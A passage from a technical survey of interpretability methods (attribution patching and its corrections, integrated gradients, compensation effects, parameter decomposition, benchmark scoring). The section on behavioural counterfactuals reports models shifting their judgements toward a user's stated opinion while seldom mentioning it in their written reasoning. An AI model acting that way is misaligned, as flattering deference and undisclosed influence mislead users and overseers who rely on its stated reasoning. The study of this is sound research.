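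Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with IG on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. An SAE is a separately trained network that represents a layer's activations using many directions, or latents, only a few of which are active on any one input. In Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits for subject–verb agreement that were about as faithful as those from IG with ten steps, without the extra runs. However, RelP requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture. LRP's scores can also differ between two networks that compute the same function, as with networks A and B, even though real patching of the input would give the same result for both.

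### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. The error of attribution patching is

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ

Their reliability score compares the first part of the error with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

In the worked example, R is 0.545 / 0.141, or 3.9, a clear sign that the estimate may be far off. The actual error is 5.8 times the estimate, because the remainder is also large.

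The whole matrix H would take far too much computation, but we only need its product with δ. We compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result to get Hδ. Another dot product with δ gives δᵀHδ. The Hessian-vector product (HVP) correction adds half of this number to Δ̂. It takes 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching in their measurements. The correction can overshoot if δ is large, so a multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps and corrects each one, which reduces the bound on the error in proportion to 1/K².

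Zhang and Wang's main theoretical claim is that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component and not from curvature at the component itself. For a neuron that applies a function h to its input z, followed by the rest of the network g, the second derivative of g(h(z)) is

g″(h(z)) × h′(z)² + g′(h(z)) × h″(z)

A local correction uses only h″. In three families of models, the full second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as h″ and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with ½h″δ² gave errors above 750 percent. But this formula leaves out g′, which converts a change in the neuron's value into a change in the output, so it would usually fail even if all the curvature were local.

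The claim is right for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which enters the rest of the network through a linear step, so any curvature must come later. But their own results contradict the claim for neurons. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same effect as patching it just after, since the first value determines the second. Yet the median error of attribution patching in Pythia-410M was 35.2 percent before the activation function and 4.3 percent after it. Only the activation function lies between the two, so it must cause most of the error. The HVP correction reduces the error before the activation function to 11.7 percent, because H includes local curvature too. But patching after the activation function is simpler and more accurate, which is why Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to do so.

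### Results by model size and cost

For their main comparison, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest real effects in each test and divided the average error by the range of real effects. Here, IG averages the gradient while only one head changes, which approaches the exact effect of patching that head. The factual task replaces one word of a factual prompt with a random token.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | IG, ten steps |
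| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

One step of HVP overshot badly on Pythia-410M, and five steps corrected most of the error. By Zhang and Wang's count, five steps of HVP and ten of IG both need ten backward passes per head. With that many passes, the two were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and HVP was slightly better on the other two. On Pythia-410M, IG had an error of 17.3 percent with ten passes and 18.5 percent with 35. Zhang and Wang report that HVP with ten passes was more accurate than IG with 35, with an error of 18.0 percent, but this result depends on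 IG having become worse with more steps.

On the factual tasks with Gemma-2-2B, HVP and IG both level off at an error of about 41 percent, even though their errors should approach zero as the number of steps grows. Because the two approximations give such similar results, both far from the reference, the remaining error probably isn't due to curvature. One possible explanation is that the estimates and the reference measure slightly different interventions.

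Zhang and Wang did not run IG on the largest models because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps for each head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching every head takes only 1,024 forward passes and gives the exact effects, so IG on one head at a time is useful as a benchmark for accuracy but unnecessary in practice. HVP would also be unnecessary in practice if it had to treat each head separately.

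According to the paper's appendix, HVP can take less compute than patching because one product Hδ can cover all the heads, with each head's correction taken from its own part of the result. However, that part also includes the head's interactions with all the other heads in δ. For x₁ × x₂, suppose both features go from 1 to 0. Setting x₁ alone to 0 changes the output by −1, which attribution patching estimates exactly. A separate HVP correction for x₁ is correctly zero, but the shared product adds ½ and makes the estimate −½, which is the share IG would give x₁ with the sign reversed. With the shared product, the estimate for one head can therefore reflect a share of a joint change instead of the effect of removing that head alone. The low error on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that such interactions were small in that test, but they may not be small elsewhere.

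### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the estimates that need it.

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose reliability score R is above a threshold, such as 0.1 or 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates with the HVP correction.

This can help, for example, with a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names in IOI prompts. The head's real effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so it would be missing from most circuits. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the real effect, and moves the head up to 12th.

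The score detects most large errors, but it also flags many smaller ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. On GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97 percent of the improvement from correcting every estimate, with 28 percent of the computation. In a separate test on three larger models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7 to 19 percent of the components and reduced the median error by only 10 to 30 percent, far less than correcting every estimate did.

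The correction can fail to fix the estimate even for a correctly flagged component. If patching changes the input of the sigmoid from 10 to −10, the true effect is almost −1. The first-order estimate is −0.0009, and R is about 10, so the component is flagged. But the correction only changes the estimate to −0.01, because the curvature at 10 is also nearly zero. In a flat region, such as the negative side of a ReLU, the slope and curvature are both exactly zero and give no information about what happens further away. For a flagged component, one real patching run is safer than a separate correction and takes less compute.

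Attribution patching may need no correction for small enough pieces of the network. On about 2,500 SAE latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, its uncorrected estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the real effects. The HVP correction reduced the average error by 81 to 86 percent, but that error was already small.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses real patching to improve the other estimates. On a single prompt, its method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components, calculates the median error of their estimates and uses it to correct the estimates for the remaining components. Over many prompts for the same task, it uses a few of them to learn which components attribution patching repeatedly gets wrong. The size of a component's usual error helps decide what to patch on later prompts, and its direction helps correct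 the component's average effect. Learning these errors takes additional runs, which are worthwhile only in long analyses. The experiments cover language models on controlled tasks. The method has not been tested on SAE latents, where the large number of components makes real patching most computationally demanding.

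## Redundant and interacting components

In the previous section, the test of a gradient estimate was how well it predicted the effect of patching one component. Even a perfect prediction can mislead, because patching or ablating one component shows only what happens while the others remain available. If two components can do the same job, like the two features in min(1, x₁ + x₂), ablating either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

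### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if every other layer keeps its original output. The total effect is the change in that logit after ablating the layer and letting all later layers recompute their outputs. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. The 1,209 test prompts each asked for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

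For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less when an ablated attention layer no longer raises it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6, which understates the layer's direct contribution.

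A total effect of zero can have two different causes. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with the function y = x + f(x, u), where x normally equals the input u.

- In erasure, f is always −x. The output is 0 whether or not we ablate x, and nothing that x contributes ever reaches it.
- In self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u when we set x to 0. The output is u in both cases, but in the intact network all of it comes from x.

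Ablating x alone can't distinguish the two cases. This requires comparing f's activity before and after the ablation, because f is inactive in the intact network only in self-repair.

Earlier work on the IOI task found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small and suggested that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. The study ablated whole layers on factual prompts, so it doesn't show which heads compensate or how common compensation is on other text.

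### Compensation inside an attention head

Compensation can also happen within a single component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) describes an attention head that puts half its weight on each of two tokens with value 1 and almost none on a third token with value 0, so its output is 1. If we ablate the first token's attention score (the number that goes into the softmax), the softmax moves the weight to the second token and the output stays at 1. The output drops to 0 only if we ablate both scores, which moves the weight to the third token. Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's firing squad example, in which two soldiers shoot and either shot is fatal, so stopping one of them doesn't prevent the death.

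The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let aⱼ be the attention score of token j, sⱼ its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ the gradient of the output z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all other tokens k

Raising one token's score raises its weight and lowers the other weights by the same total. If the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, the gradients g for their weights are equal, so the effects of the gain and the loss nearly cancel. For example, if the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and their gradients are 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is only 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098.

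AtP\* would not solve this problem, because the true effect of one patch is also tiny here. Removing the first token lowers the output only from 0.98 to 0.96.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, instead changes the backward pass by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature. This makes the weights more even, so tokens with different values count for more. At a temperature of 2, the gradient in the example roughly doubles, to 0.021. They chose this rule by experiment, because it approximated the effect of ablating several scores together, and nothing guarantees that its estimates are the right size. Like RelP, GIM also holds normalization fixed. Otherwise, ablating one component shrinks the total that the layer normalizes, which scales up all the other contributions.

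### Counting one effect twice

When components work jointly, removing them one at a time overstates their total effect. In x₁ × x₂, setting either input to zero removes the whole product, so the two removal effects add up to twice the total. Edin and colleagues show that a gradient estimate can count even a single input twice if that input reaches a product by two routes.

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both may depend on the same value X. Suppose X is 3, the query is 4X = 12 and the key is 5X = 15, so the product is 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 360. This is twice the actual change because the whole product is counted once through the query, in the first term, and again through the key, in the second.

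GIM divides such gradients by 2, which gives the correct total of 180, but this works only if the baseline is zero. If X instead goes from 3 to 1, the product falls by 160, while the halved estimate is 120. IG gives the correct total in both cases.

### The number of combinations

To find every backup and every joint effect by experiment, we would have to test every combination of intact and ablated components. With n components there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each takes one run of the model. Ten components need 1,024 runs, twenty need about a million, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would need about 2 × 10⁴³. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives this exponential growth as one of the main limits of causal interventions.

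Testing all pairs of those heads takes only 10,296 runs and would reveal any head with a single backup. But if any one of three heads is enough for a behaviour, ablating two of them still doesn't change the behaviour. There are also only 2ⁿ combinations if each component is either left intact or removed completely. If we can ablate components partially, there are infinitely many.

### When ablation and patching disagree

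An experiment's result depends on what we replace a component with, as well as on which components we test together. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave a language model prompts with 200 letters, each B or C. Their output score was the difference between the logits of two incorrect answer words. They studied the count effect, Δ, which is how much this score differs between prompts with 150 Bs and prompts with 50.

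Sets of attention heads were tested in two ways at the last position of the prompt. Ablation zeroes the heads' outputs for both counts, leaving a count effect of Δ′. Mean patching replaces the heads' outputs with their averages from the other count, which moves the output score towards that count's value by Γ.

removal = 1 − |Δ′| / |Δ|  recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

A perfect result is 1 on either measure, and Li and colleagues average the recovery over both directions of patching.

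Two invented cases show how the measures can contradict each other. In both, we test a head with output h, and the output score is 3 at the high count and 1 at the low count, so Δ is 2.

| | Switch | Head with a backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output score | c × h | h, or b if h is 0 |
| Values at high and low count | c is 3 and 1, h is always 1 | h and b are both 3 and 1 |
| Count effect after ablating h | 0 | 2 |
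| Removal | 1 | 0 |
| Shift after patching h | 0 | 2 |
| Recovery | 0 | 1 |

The switch carries no information about the count, but the output depends on it, so ablating it disrupts the output and patching it has no effect. The head with a backup does carry the count. Ablating that head activates the backup, which hides the head's role, while patching it supplies a nonzero value that the rest of the model uses as usual.

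In Pythia-410M, Li and colleagues searched for sets of up to 12 heads that scored well on both removal and recovery. With all the Bs first, one head scored 0.91 on removal and 0.97 on recovery. With all the Cs first, 12 heads reached only 0.66 and 0.76. A simpler method that selected heads by sensitivity alone found 12 with better removal (0.70) but worse recovery (0.65), so which set looks better depends on the intervention. Li and colleagues evaluated each set as a whole because heads interact. In small pools that they examined more closely, adding a head made the combined score worse in 17 to 31 percent of the cases tested.

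Some of the selected heads also affected the model's performance on a task in ordinary language. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only letter prompts with yes/no answers, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they ablated random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads affect both tasks, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence.

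### From gradient scores to random ablation

One line of research splits a network's weights into components. It first scored these components by their gradients, then replaced the scores with tests of many combinations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for components that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed only a few at a time. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), scores every component on an input by its gradient attribution. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's.

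Braun and colleagues used gradients because an exact answer would require running the network once for every combination of ablated pieces. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but it required a good choice of k in advance, and each piece took up as much memory as the whole network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped the gradient scores, which they considered often poor approximations of causal importance. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

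W ≈ Σ꜀ U꜀V꜀ᵀ

Each piece reads one direction of the layer's input, V꜀, and writes to one direction of its output, U꜀. A small trained network predicts the causal importance g of each piece on each input, between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

A piece with g = 1 always stays intact, and a piece with g = 0 may get any mask from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same whatever combination of r values we choose for the pieces. A piece is therefore unimportant only if ablating it by any amount, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, barely changes the output.

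SPD's definition of an unimportant piece is much stricter than a test that only removes all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5, so both are important under SPD's definition.

SPD can't test every value of r, so it draws random ones at each training step. A separate penalty keeps g low. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD could not decompose in practice.

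### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks can easily miss a damaging combination. If 50 pieces each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1, a random mask typically changes the logit by about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 50 pieces that add to the logit lowers it by 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the masks that do the most damage. Their method is called VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. The search follows gradients, but the decomposition has to pass an actual run with the masks it finds. The quantity that training minimizes, the loss, has five terms with adjustable weights β:

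L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_imp + β₄L_freq + β₅L_Δ

| Term | What it penalizes | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L_adv | Change in the output under the most damaging masks found | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)) with adversarial masks |
| L_rand | Change in the output under random masks | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)) with random masks |
| L_imp | High importance values | Σ꜀ g꜀ᵖ, averaged over token positions |
| L_freq | Pieces that many positions need | Σ꜀ g꜀ᵖ × log₂(1 + G꜀), averaged over token positions |
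| L_Δ | Difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces | Mean square of W − Σ꜀ U꜀V꜀ᵀ |

Here D is the KL divergence, W′ is the set of masked weights, p is a positive constant and G꜀ is the sum of g꜀ᵖ over all positions in the batch. Without L_freq, the method could merge unrelated mechanisms into one piece that is important on more inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they started with, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

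The selected pieces reproduce much but not all of the model's behaviour. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71 on held-out text (lower is better). Under random masks the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training computation. With only the pieces of nonzero importance, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 percent.

The decomposition is also far from robust to every combination of ablations. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some of this divergence may be harmless, since an adversary can add up tiny effects from many pieces that barely matter, as in the example with 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would rule out some useful short descriptions, but they don't know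 how much robustness is enough.

### What the pieces show about a prediction

For a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the number of pieces further. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They found 150 pieces that matter for this prediction. Using the pieces' importance values as masks raised the probability to 1.000, while damaging masks lowered it to 0.443. When a subset predicts "her" more confidently than the full model, it is leaving out something that normally lowers the probability.

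Leaving out the adversarial search makes explanations look much simpler. For the closing bracket in "< u , v >", learning masks without that search found only 14 pieces. These pieces predicted the bracket correctly under the learned masks but failed completely under adversarial ones. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in other work that finds circuits by learning masks.

An apparent interaction can also depend on the choice of output score, as it does for two of the 14 pieces. The full model gives the bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating one piece lowers this to 0.158, ablating the other lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. In probabilities, the separate drops add up to 0.69, well above the joint drop of 0.50, as if the pieces overlapped. In log odds, the separate drops add up to 3.19, almost exactly the joint drop of 3.22. Most of the apparent overlap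 arises because a probability can't fall below zero.

VPD still uses gradients to draw its graphs of how pieces influence each other. For an arrow from piece c′ to piece c, the attribution is

(∂a꜀ / ∂a꜀′)\* × a꜀′ × g꜀′

where a is how strongly a piece responds to the current activations, and the asterisk means that the gradient may not pass through any other piece. The arrow therefore measures only direct influence. These gradients have the usual weaknesses, such as underestimating influence through a saturated softmax.

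As Bushnaq and colleagues state, the graphs don't explain how the network computes its output. An arrow shows how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. So far, these researchers have moved from gradients to interventions for deciding which pieces matter, but not for measuring the connections between them.

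### Learning an order by intervening on sets

Matryoshka attribution avoids the 2ⁿ combinations by learning a single order of importance. Each of N components, such as attention heads, has a score s that starts at 0. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a number k at random between 1 and N − 1.
2. Give each component a mask α = σ(s + cₖ), where σ is the sigmoid. The constant cₖ is the same for all components and makes the masks add up to k.
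3. Run the model with each component's value replaced by a blend: α times the value it computes in this run, plus 1 − α times its value on a counterfactual input.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original behaviour better.

The final scores rank the components, so the best k always lie within the best k + 1, like nesting dolls.

The first training step is closely related to IG. All the scores are 0 at that point, so every mask equals the same fraction, t = k/N. Drawing k at random is then like choosing a random point on IG's straight path from the counterfactual input (t = 0) to the actual one (t = 1). Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the expected score of component i is

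E[sᵢ] = −(η/6) × (IGᵢ − average IG over all components) + an error of order 1/N

This is IG for the training loss, with the gradient at each point of the path weighted by 6t(1 − t), so the middle counts most. Because of the minus sign, components that lower the loss get higher scores. The masks follow a straight path, but the values inside the network may not change linearly.

The relation holds only on average and only for the first step. After that, the masks differ between components, so training evaluates the model on uneven mixtures that are not on IG's path. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the learned scores, because they are neither complete nor linear. But a ranking describes only N nested sets of components out of 2ᴺ possible sets. A low rank doesn't show that a component has no role, because if two components can replace each other, a good ranking may put one first and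 the other near the end, where it adds little.

### What the benchmark score measures

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 when it ranked connections between components, and the next-best entry scored 1.95. The benchmark covers tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four language models. It keeps the k highest-ranked parts, replaces the rest with their values on a counterfactual input, and measures the logit of the right answer minus that of the counterfactual's answer. If d(k) is this difference, N the number of parts and pᵢ the share of parts kept, then

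F(k) = (d(k) − d(0)) / (d(N) − d(0))

score = Σᵢ ½ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ) × (F(kᵢ) + F(kᵢ₊₁))

F is 0 when the benchmark replaces every part of the model and 1 when the circuit matches the full model. The score is the area under the curve of F against circuit size, measured at ten sizes from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's parts.

Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in this score. F has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for failures at others. And a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so the circuits that scored 5.6, almost three times the runner-up's score, exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, probably because they leave out parts that oppose it.

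The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the area. Sizes from 50 to 100 percent make up half of it, while sizes up to 10 percent make up only a tenth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because F has to reach 1 when every part is back in place.

Arora and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one and gives equal weight to each doubling of the circuit's size. Matryoshka attribution scored higher than IG on compactness for some types of component and slightly lower for others. Drawing small values of k more often during training put it ahead of IG but lowered its benchmark score. Its advantage is therefore much smaller for someone who wants a small circuit that gives the right answers.

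When the benchmark's components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, patching them one at a time gave rankings similar to the learned ones. Interactions may therefore matter less for ranking such large components on these tasks than the Hydra effect suggests.

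## Using attribution and intervention together

Intervening on a component measures its effect on the model's prediction, but doing this for every component is too slow. Researchers therefore often start with attribution scores, which are quick to compute but only estimate the effect, and then intervene on the components that score highest. This works well only if they also test some components that score low.

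### From a question to a test

The steps below use the model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. State the question and the output score. To ask which attention heads make the model prefer Rome to Paris, use the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Decide at this point how large a change will count as an effect.
2. Choose a baseline for the attribution and a replacement for the intervention, and make them match if possible. Scores computed against "The Louvre is in" estimate the effect of patching in values from that prompt, not the effect of setting a head to zero. The replacement must also be one that the model can process normally.
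3. Rank the heads by the absolute value of their attribution. A signed ranking would put heads that strongly favour Paris at the bottom.
4. Patch the top heads one at a time, then do the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.
5. Sample the rest of the ranking for heads that the attribution missed. Include any whose reliability score shows that curvature makes the estimate doubtful.
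6. Patch groups of heads, because other heads may compensate for the loss of one.
7. Repeat the test on new prompts, without changing the list of heads.

Patching the random heads in step 4 measures how much any patch disturbs the output. If patching the top heads changes the output score by 0.5 on average and patching random heads changes it by 0.4, the ranking is only slightly better than choosing heads at random.

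Step 7 guards against selecting heads by luck. Suppose 100 heads have no average effect, but the choice of prompts adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each measured average. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.25. On new prompts, that head's measured effect will be zero on average.

### Checking what the ranking missed

Kramár and colleagues call the patching in step 4 verification. They go down the AtP\* ranking one component at a time until they run out of budget. This can leave out components that AtP\* ranked too low, so they add a diagnostic for those they have not patched:

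1. Put each of these components into a random subset, independently, with probability p.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect on the output score.
3. Repeat with many subsets, and with different prompt pairs if there are several.
4. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of the subsets that don't.

If the components' effects add up, the effects of the other components cancel out of this difference, d, so it estimates the component's own effect. Every run provides information about all the components.

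The statistical test starts from the hypothesis that a missed component has an effect of at least θ, and looks for evidence against it. For each component, Welch's t-test computes

t = (θ − |d|) / s

where s is the standard error of d. A large t is evidence that the component's effect is smaller than θ. To claim that no missed component reaches θ, we need to reject the hypothesis for every component, so the one with the weakest evidence decides. The smallest θ that passes is an upper confidence bound on the missed effects. If the deciding component has d = 0.02 and s = 0.05, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 0.02 + 1.64 × 0.05 = 0.10. Four times as many runs would halve s and lower the bound to about 0.06, if d stayed the same.

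The test assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold in their data. They suggest a bootstrap, which resamples the measurements, as a more reliable alternative that requires more computation.

Additivity is a stronger assumption. Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact only in pairs, then on average

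d = the component's own effect + p × the sum of its interactions with the others

Suppose two heads can replace each other, so patching either one alone changes nothing but patching both lowers the output score by 1. With p = 0.1, d is only −0.1 for each head. A bound of 0.2 on single effects would be correct, but it wouldn't limit the joint effect of 1. Interactions can also cancel a single effect in d. If a component has an effect of 1 and interactions of −1 with each of ten others, its expected d is zero. A smaller p reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so the test needs more runs.

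A bound on average effects can also miss components that matter only on certain prompts. Kramár and colleagues used 120 IOI prompt pairs built from six names and occasionally saw a component respond to just one name. Such a component's effect may be large on a few pairs but small on average.

### When the score and the effect disagree

After the test, each component falls into one of four groups.

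| Attribution | Measured effect | Possible explanations | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Large | The component carries the difference between the two prompts; many unrelated tasks need it; the replacement disrupts the model | Use another valid replacement; measure the effect on unrelated tasks |
| High | Small | The gradient overestimates the effect of a large change; later layers compensate; another component can do the same job | Make the change in small steps; hold later layers at their original values; ablate several components together |
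| Low | Large | The gradient is nearly zero at the actual value; positive and negative effects cancel in the estimate; the replacement changes something that the baseline leaves alone | Average the gradient over several steps; use the baseline's value as the replacement |
| Low | Small | The component doesn't matter here; it has a backup; it matters only on other prompts | Ablate groups; patch in the opposite direction; try other prompts |

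Small steps are useful because a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change almost exactly. If an attribution patching score is wrong even for a tiny change, there is probably a software error, or the attribution and the experiment use different output scores. If the prediction is right at first and the effect then levels off, the response is curved. Holding the later layers at their original values stops them from compensating, which shows whether they cause the levelling off.

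This check doesn't work the same way for IG when all the components change together. A component can correctly receive a share of the total even though removing it alone has no effect, as with min(1, x₁ + x₂). Removing the components together shows whether they have a joint effect.

### A suggestion that models rarely mention

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* to study how a user's opinion affects a model's written reasoning. They gave Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model real-life anecdotes and asked whether each anecdote's author was in the wrong. One version of each prompt added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

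This suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent and DeepSeek's from 72.3 to 62.5 percent, measured against an online community's judgements. Each model gave 500 responses to prompts containing the suggestion, and a keyword search and manual check found that Gemma mentioned it in only 4 and DeepSeek in 113. The search may have missed some mentions, but someone reading the responses would clearly miss most of the influence.

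Two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance, so Im and colleagues kept the response fixed. They ran the model on that response after each version of the prompt and compared the next-token probabilities using KL divergence, averaged over the response.

Im and colleagues then trained a small network, the edit module, that adds a vector to the model's activations at every token, about halfway through the layers. They trained it to make the model's predictions after one prompt match its predictions after the other. For DeepSeek, the edits removed 47.8 percent of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. When they trained the module to copy the other prompt's activations instead, it removed only 20.4 percent. For Gemma, training it to copy activations could even increase the divergence, so closer activations didn't guarantee closer predictions.

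Im and colleagues applied IG to the reduction in KL divergence that all the edits achieved together, with no edits as the baseline. They scaled the edits from zero to full strength in 16 steps and used IG to divide the reduction among the edits. For each response, they took the five edits with the largest absolute scores and five random ones. They removed each of these edits in turn, leaving the rest in place, and measured the change in KL divergence. The table gives the median rank correlation between the scores and these measured effects.

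| Prediction | Gemma | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IG score | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP score | 0.18 | 0.16 |

IG did better than edit size, so its scores reflect more than the tendency of large edits to have large effects. For DeepSeek, though, size alone was a fairly good guide. The selection of edits also makes a high correlation easier to get, because half of the ten have extreme scores. When Im and colleagues included every token in ten responses per model, the correlations were lower. They suspect that noise dominates among the many edits with scores near zero. IG was therefore useful for finding a few influential edits, but these results don't support using it to rank all of them.

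Even a perfect ranking of the edits would describe only the edited model, and the edit module might not use the same route as the suggestion. Im and colleagues therefore used the scores only to form a hypothesis about the original model. High scores were common on the words of the final question ("Is the author in the wrong?") and on filler such as indents, line breaks and punctuation. In Gemma, 29.5 percent of the four-space indents had scores in the top 5 percent.

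To test the hypothesis, they removed the edit module and patched the original model's activations at these positions with their values under the other prompt. Patching both the question and the filler removed 16.2 percent of the KL divergence for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek. Patching only the filler removed 11.4 percent in Gemma, and patching only the question removed 11.3 percent in DeepSeek. These patches removed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

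This is better evidence than the correlations, because it comes from the unedited model. It shows that the question and filler positions carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80 percent of the divergence remained. Tokens before the suggestion have identical activations under both prompts, so patching them has no effect, and a strict control would choose random tokens only from those after the suggestion. The study covers one suggestion and one dataset, so it doesn't show whether other influences travel through the same positions.

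### Choosing latents to intervene on

Researchers often look for the SAE latents behind a behaviour by checking which latents tend to be active when it occurs. They then ablate those latents, or steer the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether a latent's association with the output predicts the effects of these interventions.

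The study used four language models, each with an SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. It selected latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. For each latent, it compared two predictions, one from a linear regression of the answer's log-probability on the latent's score at the last token and one from the gradient.

| Test | Gradient | Regression |
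| --- | --- | --- |
| Small-step steering: measured effect as a share of the prediction (medians) | About 100% | 0.25–0.76% |
| Ablating one latent: predictions with the right sign | 91–97% | 17–35% |

The steering result for the gradient is mainly a check on the software, since a gradient should predict the effect of small steps. Ablation is a harder test because it can make a large change. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, so the regression's 17 to 35 percent looks worse than guessing. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the regression predicted almost no change for about a third of one set of selected latents, although the gradient predicted one. Almost none of these latents were ever active at the last token, the only position the regression used.

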